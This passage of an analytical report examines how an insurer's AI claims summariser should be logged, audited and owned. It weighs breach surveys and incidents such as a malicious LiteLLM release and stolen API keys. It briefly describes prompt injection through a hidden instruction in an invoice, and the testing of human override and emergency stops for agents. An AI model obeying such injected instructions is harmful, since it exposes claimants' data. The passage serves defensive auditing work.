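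The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but they were probably among the most damaging. A log entry can link a person to a question and a date, while an image may reveal nothing about who made it.

The data went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai. They thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. This is only partly reassuring, because the best evidence would be an access log for the storage area, which outside researchers would not normally have. The insurer should keep such a log for its own archive so it can tell who has read the stored prompts.

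The retention period determines how much a thief can take. At 2,000 summaries a day, the insurer would hold 60,000 after 30 days and 365,000 after six months. It can reduce the risk and keep the evidence by moving older entries to encrypted storage that only two people acting together can open. This would delay an investigator by a few hours, but one stolen password would not be enough to read those entries.

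### What an outside auditor examines

An auditor needs more than logs. CoSAI expects verifiable evidence for every responsibility in its framework and sorts that evidence into five categories. The last column of the table applies these categories to the claims summariser.

| Category | CoSAI's examples | What an auditor could ask the insurer for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | AI policy, ethics review records | The rule on who may read the content log |
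| Technical | Model cards, software component lists, interface specifications | The logging settings for every Region |
| Operational | Audit logs, telemetry, alerts | All entries for ten summaries of the auditor's choice |
| Assessment | Penetration tests, bias evaluations, red-team reports | The latest attempt to get past the gateway |
| Attestation | SOC 2 Type II reports, ISO certificates | The platform provider's report and the services it covers |

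CoSAI also names the primary evidence for each of its five layers, but does not list operational evidence as primary for any of them. For the platform layer, the primary evidence is attestation and technical evidence, such as SOC 2 reports and guardrail settings. CoSAI includes logs among its more detailed examples and publishes fuller requirements in a separate workbook. But an auditor who collected only the primary evidence could approve the insurer's system without examining any logs.

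CoSAI asks for more logging and testing as agents become more independent. Where a person starts every action, as with the claims summariser, standard application logs and a list of permitted tools are enough. If an agent acts and a person approves or supervises, the organisation should test every quarter that people can override it. For the most independent agents, CoSAI asks for comprehensive logs of actions and of messages between agents, and a test of the emergency stop every month or after each deployment.

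The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) give auditors more direct instructions. Auditors should confirm that the customer commissions an independent assessment at least once a year, and that the people who manage the AI systems neither influence nor control it. They should check whether someone collects and reviews logs of calls to the provider. They should also ask for real examples, such as prompt templates, change tickets and rollback plans, and interview staff about what happens after the provider updates a model.

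An auditor who starts with the insurer's approval forms and looks for the matching deployments will miss any deployment that had no form. To find those, the auditor has to start with the administrative log and look for the matching forms. Testing whether a log is complete requires another source, such as the platform's bill. If the bill shows 44,000 model calls in a month and the access log shows 41,000, somebody has to explain the other 3,000.

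A random sample is often enough when there are many events. If 5% of changes lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one. The insurer may deploy only a dozen versions a year, so its auditor should check every one.

### What a provider's certificate leaves out

Cloud providers usually answer customers' security questions with a certificate or an auditor's report. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent accountant assesses whether a service company's controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. CoSAI treats such a report as part of the minimum evidence from a platform provider, along with a summary of penetration tests and commitments on how quickly the provider will respond to incidents.

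The accountant's report on the provider's controls is useful because the insurer can't inspect the provider's buildings or interview its engineers, and it would be impractical for thousands of customers to do so. The accountant may confirm that the content log works when a customer switches it on, but has no reason to check whether the insurer has switched it on. Every customer can receive the same report, including those with no content log.

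SOC 2 reports usually list controls that customers must operate themselves for the report's conclusions to hold. The insurer should start with that list, because the provider's audit does not cover those controls. It should also check which services and dates the report covers, since a new endpoint may not be included yet.

The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. The customer's own assessment should cover its pipeline, the division of responsibilities and its settings on the provider's service, so the claims summariser needs three separate checks.

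| What needs checking | Evidence | Who can arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's buildings, staff and software | The provider's SOC 2 Type II report | Platform provider |
| The insurer's permissions, filters and logging settings | An independent review of the insurer's cloud account | Insurer |
| The gateway and its record of handlers' names | An inspection or test under the contract | Insurer, if the contract allows it |

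The gateway is the easiest to miss because it is outside both the provider's report and the insurer's cloud account. Under the alliance's guidelines, auditors should confirm that the customer's contracts include audit requirements for vendors. Without such a clause, the contractor could refuse an inspection, and the insurer would have to trust the contractor that the only record naming the handlers is accurate.

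All three checks could still miss a fault like Copilot's. A customer's settings would have been correct, and Korman notes that Microsoft promoted Copilot as able to comply with HIPAA, the US health information law, which requires audit controls. A customer could have found the problem only by comparing known actions with the log, and would then have needed Microsoft to fix it.

After an audit, the alliance's guidelines call for a correction plan with regular progress reports, and for proof from vendors that they have fixed their share of the problems. If the insurer decides to put off a repair, perhaps because a second log account would cost too much this year, the auditor should look for a formal record of that decision. The record should name the person who accepted the risk, so that the head of security knows about it before any leak.

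## The argument that gaps in ownership and logging decide security

The insurer could name an owner for every setting and keep complete logs, but both cost money that it could spend on other defences, such as testing its model against hostile input. The argument for putting ownership and logging first has five premises:

1. Securing a system means preventing attacks, detecting them, containing them and recovering from them.
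2. Prevention depends on settings that someone must choose and maintain.
3. Detection and investigation depend on records made before anyone needs them.
4. On a shared platform, the party able to act is often not the one that bears the loss.
5. Settings without an owner tend to stay at their defaults.

Therefore, gaps in ownership and logging often decide whether an attack succeeds and how much harm it does.

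The premises show how a gap can lead to harm but not how often it does, so the word "often" in the conclusion needs separate evidence from surveys and incidents.

### What counts as securing a system

IBM's annual study of breach costs gives some support for including detection and containment. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the current edition, which IBM (2026) paid for and analysed. It covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Delay may explain part of the difference, but a skilled intruder might both stay hidden for longer and steal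 more.

A critic could object that this definition makes the conclusion too easy to reach. If detection is part of security by definition, every missing log is a security failure, even one that harmed nobody. And once a claimant's medical report has leaked, no investigation can make it private again. A fairer test is whether an owner or a log would have prevented or reduced the harm, with a better explanation afterwards counted as a separate and lesser benefit.

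### How much prevention depends on settings

More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins. A compromised plug-in may itself result from a misconfiguration, such as a credential with more permissions than it needed, or from another company's faulty code.

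The study's best-known figure concerns access controls, such as role-based permissions and multi-factor authentication. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, a close reading of the full study, reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, down from 97% in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). IBM draws a new sample each year, so the fall doesn't show that anyone improved. IBM (2025) also described the organisations with AI-related breaches as "a small representation of the researched population" when it announced the 97% figure.

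The 92% is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the whole 2026 sample, 40% of organisations applied access controls to AI models and data, which allows a rough estimate:

- With an AI-related breach: about 126 organisations, of which 8%, or 10, had proper controls.
- Without one: about 476 organisations. If 241 organisations in the whole sample had controls, 231 of them were in this group, or 49%.

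The gap between 8% and 49% probably overstates the case for access controls. The 8% figure is for "proper" controls and the 49% figure is for any controls, and a manager whose model has just leaked data is unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

Some attacks succeed even where every setting has a careful owner. An attacker who hides an instruction in a repair invoice needs no credential or open port. In IBM's 2025 edition, 17% of organisations with an AI security incident reported prompt injection and 15% reported data poisoning, with more than one answer allowed. Emerging Europe gives the 2026 average cost as $5.89 million for prompt injection and $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations that affected AI.

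An owner who can't prevent an injection attack can still use settings to limit what an injected instruction can achieve. If the claims summariser can open only the current claim file, a malicious invoice can't make it reveal anyone else's.

A malicious software update can also compromise a well-configured system. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker took control of LiteLLM's code repositories in October 2026 and distributed a version of the gateway that stole credentials. LiteLLM says its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so it would presumably have passed a signature check. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Even with a long random administrator key and a closed network, the insurer's contractor could have installed it as a routine update.

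The attack began with the master key to an internal tool at the supplier, LiteLLM. In May, the company had accidentally published a configuration file containing the key. It noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Revoking it would have stopped the attack, but none of the victims could have done that.

### Whether anyone reads the records in time

An investigator can use only records that already exist, and surveys suggest that many organisations don't have enough of them. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of financial firms, 20% of respondents reported a known AI security incident and another 21% were unsure whether they had had one, according to Business Wire. Some of the unsure respondents may work at firms with good logs but never see them.

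The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* summarises another survey, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Shared identities probably explain much of this, since 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity.

An organisation with poor records may still learn of a breach from someone else. In IBM's 2025 edition, organisations' own security teams and tools detected 50% of breaches, well-meaning outsiders reported 31%, and attackers themselves disclosed 19%. Investigating a breach depends more on the victim's own records than detecting it does, because an outsider who finds stolen data may not know how the thief got in or what else is missing.

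Logs are also little help if an attacker finishes before anyone reads them. About four and a half hours after the malicious LiteLLM version appeared, the attacker was already testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could reach. A security team that read its logs every morning could easily have been too late. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers are using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks.

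An automatic alarm could react within minutes, but few organisations seem to have one for the credentials that programs use. Baker Donelson reports that 46% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study secured such credentials in their AI workflows, and that 36% of those monitored the credentials' behaviour, so only about one organisation in six did both. Logs are more useful against slower attackers, such as the one who waited four days before making heavy use of a stolen Bedrock key.

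More logging can also create risks. LiteLLM's incident report of 18 March 2026 describes a fault in its guardrail logging that exposed secret request headers, which can carry credentials. Anyone who could read those logs could have copied the secrets.

### Who can act and who pays

The Railway breach showed that customers can pay when a platform loses their keys. Greig quotes Google's researchers, who expect resellers of stolen access to keep "passing the billing costs to victims before compromises are detected". The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of OpenCode's users. OpenCode was responsible for protecting the keys, but those users risked paying for calls made with stolen keys.

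The loss can also reach people who have no contract. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) concerns the three hosting firms whose breaches Dragos found with its marked prompts. If a prompt contained a patient's details, the patient had probably never heard of the firm that lost the data. Breached companies can also pass on their costs. In IBM's 2025 edition, 45% of organisations said they would raise prices because of a breach.

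Suppliers may also refuse to treat a weakness as theirs. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a Security Boulevard article by someone who works for a security company, reports that AI vendors "almost universally" rejected the flaws the company had found, including prompt injections, as outside the scope of their security programmes. The article gives no count of vendors or reports. A vendor might reasonably reply that it can't control which documents a customer's application reads.

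Providers do have reasons to act, because they can lose business after a breach, as the three hosting firms and Zeabur did. But those losses came after the theft and didn't compensate the people whose data or money the attackers took.

Sometimes the party that can limit a loss is also the one that bears it. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the theft of a key from the evaluator METR. The lost credits were presumably METR's own, and a spending limit on the key, if the provider offered one, would have reduced the loss. Many customers of shared platforms do depend on another party to limit the losses they bear, but they often still control quotas, permissions and expiry dates.

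### What happens to settings that nobody owns

A setting without an owner tends to stay as it is because changing it is nobody's job. The LiteLLM gateways that ran without an administrator key fit this description, although some may have had an owner who made a mistake.

Research on AI agents provides broader evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* reports that many of these unknown agents remain long after their intended use has ended. The Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations have no policy for creating AI identities. In the survey on telling agents from people, a third of organisations did not know how often they replaced their agents' credentials.

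That last survey, which collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026, also included two questions about ownership. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports the answers to the second.

| Answer | Who leads on agents' identity and access? | Who is responsible when an agent does something unintended? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, together with IT |
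| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| IT | 19% | Counted with security |
| Identity team | 9% | Not reported |
| Business or product owners | Not reported | 18% |
| Unsure | Not reported | 15% |

The figures don't support Help Net Security's headline that at most companies nobody knows who owns agents' identity and access. On the first question, 77% of respondents named one of four teams, and on the second, 15% were unsure. The alliance concludes that no single team owns agents' identity and access. Different companies did choose different teams, but that isn't a problem for a company that has chosen one. The differences between teams are also small for a survey of this size. Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points around the 28%.

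Security and IT together lead on agent access at 47% of organisations but take responsibility for an agent's mistakes at only 28%. The two questions may have offered different answer options, so the gap may not be real. If it is, then at some companies one team decides what an agent can access and another is responsible for what it does, much like the split between companies on a shared platform.

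Naming an owner may achieve little if that person lacks skill, money or authority. IBM's 2025 edition offers weak evidence for this. Organisations that had appointed a chief information security officer had breach costs about $114,000 below average, among the smallest savings IBM reported. Those with software that collects and analyses security logs had costs about $212,000 below average. IBM looked at each factor separately, so neither figure shows cause and effect, and appointing an executive is a poor proxy for naming an owner for each setting.

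LiteLLM's experience in May is a more concrete warning. Somebody noticed the exposed file and had the authority to remove it, so it had some kind of owner, but the key still had to be revoked. A written procedure requiring that step might have helped more than assigning another owner.

A setting with no owner is also harmless if its default is safe. Google's permanent administrative log, for example, needs no owner at the insurer. This premise therefore supports the conclusion only for settings that have unsafe defaults or need regular attention, such as credentials and lists of permitted users.

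### Why owners and records are still missing

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) may help explain why organisations go without named owners and complete logs. It reviews 44 studies on monitoring and auditing machine-learning systems, and concludes that teams struggle to keep the tools working as part of everyday development and that a shortage of proposed tools is not the main barrier.

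Two large studies in the review, both of open-source projects, support this argument. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. The developers mostly logged training scores, run settings and system performance, and rarely kept the fairness or privacy measurements that the libraries could produce. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 repositories and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for checking models after deployment. Developers benefit from an experiment tracker immediately, but the benefit of a deployment log may come much later and go to someone else.

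Ownership is unclear partly because the work involves several professions. Nirujan and colleagues describe engineers, subject experts, business teams and compliance staff whose knowledge differs so much that it is hard to decide who should define, build, test and maintain a requirement. Organisations may also lack incentives or senior management support for work that does not immediately benefit the product.

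Owners can themselves create gaps in monitoring. When a monitoring system produces many alerts that nobody can act on, teams learn to ignore them and sometimes switch the system off. A list of owners can also go out of date, as the review found with documentation written by hand after development ends. If the engineer who owns the summariser's filters moves to another department, the list may name the wrong person for months.

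Several of the reviewed studies propose an automatic check that blocks a model's release unless the required evidence is present. The insurer could use such a check to block any new version of the summariser while its content log is off or its settings file lists no current owner. The data team would then discover the gap on release day, when it has a strong reason to fix it.

The review's evidence is indirect because it covers responsible AI, a broader field that includes fairness and transparency, and few of the studies tested their tools for long in live systems. Open-source code also doesn't show what a company records with separate software. The two reviewers often disagreed about which papers to include. Their agreement scored 0.43 when they read titles and abstracts and 0.28 when they read full papers, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled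 the differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set of studies.

### How far to trust the surveys and incidents

Companies that sell products to fix the reported problems paid for nearly all of this survey evidence. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey about ownership and helped write its questions. Anjuna commissioned the survey of financial firms, and Oasis Security commissioned the one on AI identities. A sponsor's interest affects which questions researchers ask and which answers they emphasize, though it doesn't make the figures false.

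Small differences in method can also change the results considerably. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which the security company Zenity commissioned, reports that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The alliance's survey about unknown agents reports 65% on a similar measure. In IBM's 2025 edition, 63% of organisations had no policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use, but 87% had no "policies or processes to mitigate AI risk". Anyone quoting these figures should include the survey question.

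A percentage may also cover fewer organisations than it appears to. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring approval before deploying AI fell from 45% to 38%. In the 2025 edition, however, the 45% applied only to the 37% of organisations that had AI governance policies, so it represented about 17% of all organisations in the study.

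IBM's sample is not random, and its respondents described their own organisations' failings. Emerging Europe notes that the researchers thought the sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Every organisation in it had also suffered a breach, so it can't show how many organisations with similar gaps avoided a breach.

Public incidents are a biased sample too, because a thief who quietly copies prompts is less likely to be noticed than one who runs up a large bill with a stolen key. Organisations with the worst logs may never find out that anything happened, so their incidents may not appear in surveys or news reports. That would make missing logs look less important than they are. Investigators can also easily blame a bad setting after an attack, even if the attacker would have found another way in. That would make bad settings look more important than they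 are, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Seven incidents with one condition changed

One way to test the argument is to change a single condition in known incidents and ask what would probably have happened. In the table below, a named owner is someone with the permission and time to look after the relevant setting or credential. A complete log records everything relevant, but staff read it no more closely than they did at the time. "Reduced" means the harm would have been shorter or smaller.

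| Incident | Named owner | Safer default | Complete log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI test environments connected to the internet | Prevented, if the owner had tested the connection | Prevented, with outgoing traffic blocked | Only explained |
| LiteLLM gateways that accepted the example key | Exposure probably prevented | Exposure prevented | Only explained |
| Malicious LiteLLM release | Prevented, if the owner had revoked the key in May | Prevented, if the key had expired before October | Only explained |
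| 30 hours of calls on a stolen Bedrock key | Reduced, if the vendor had warned the owner | Reduced by a spending cap | Only explained |
| Railway breach | Little effect on the unknown flaw | Reduced by a narrower credential | Only explained |
| 302.ai's public storage | Probably prevented | Prevented, unless someone opened it deliberately | Only explained |
| Copilot's missing log entries | No clear effect, since Microsoft already ran the log | No effect, since the log was on | Would have supplied the missing evidence |

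These are judgments, and they favor ownership because they assume an owner who does the job well. LiteLLM's staff could have disabled the key in May but left it working.

Either a named owner or a safer default would probably have prevented the same four incidents, so to that extent they are substitutes. A provider that ships a safe default protects customers who never appoint an owner, and a careful customer can correct an unsafe one. The Railway breach is different because a narrower credential would have limited the damage even though nobody knew about the flaw.

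A complete log prevents nothing in the table, largely because of the assumption that no one reads it live. Someone watching live could have stopped the tests after the first model reached a real system, or revoked the Bedrock key when the attacker tried one model after another.

None of the seven incidents began with prompt injection or poisoned training data. In such attacks, an owner who restricts the model's access would more often reduce the harm than prevent it, and a content log might be the only way to find the sentence that caused the harm.
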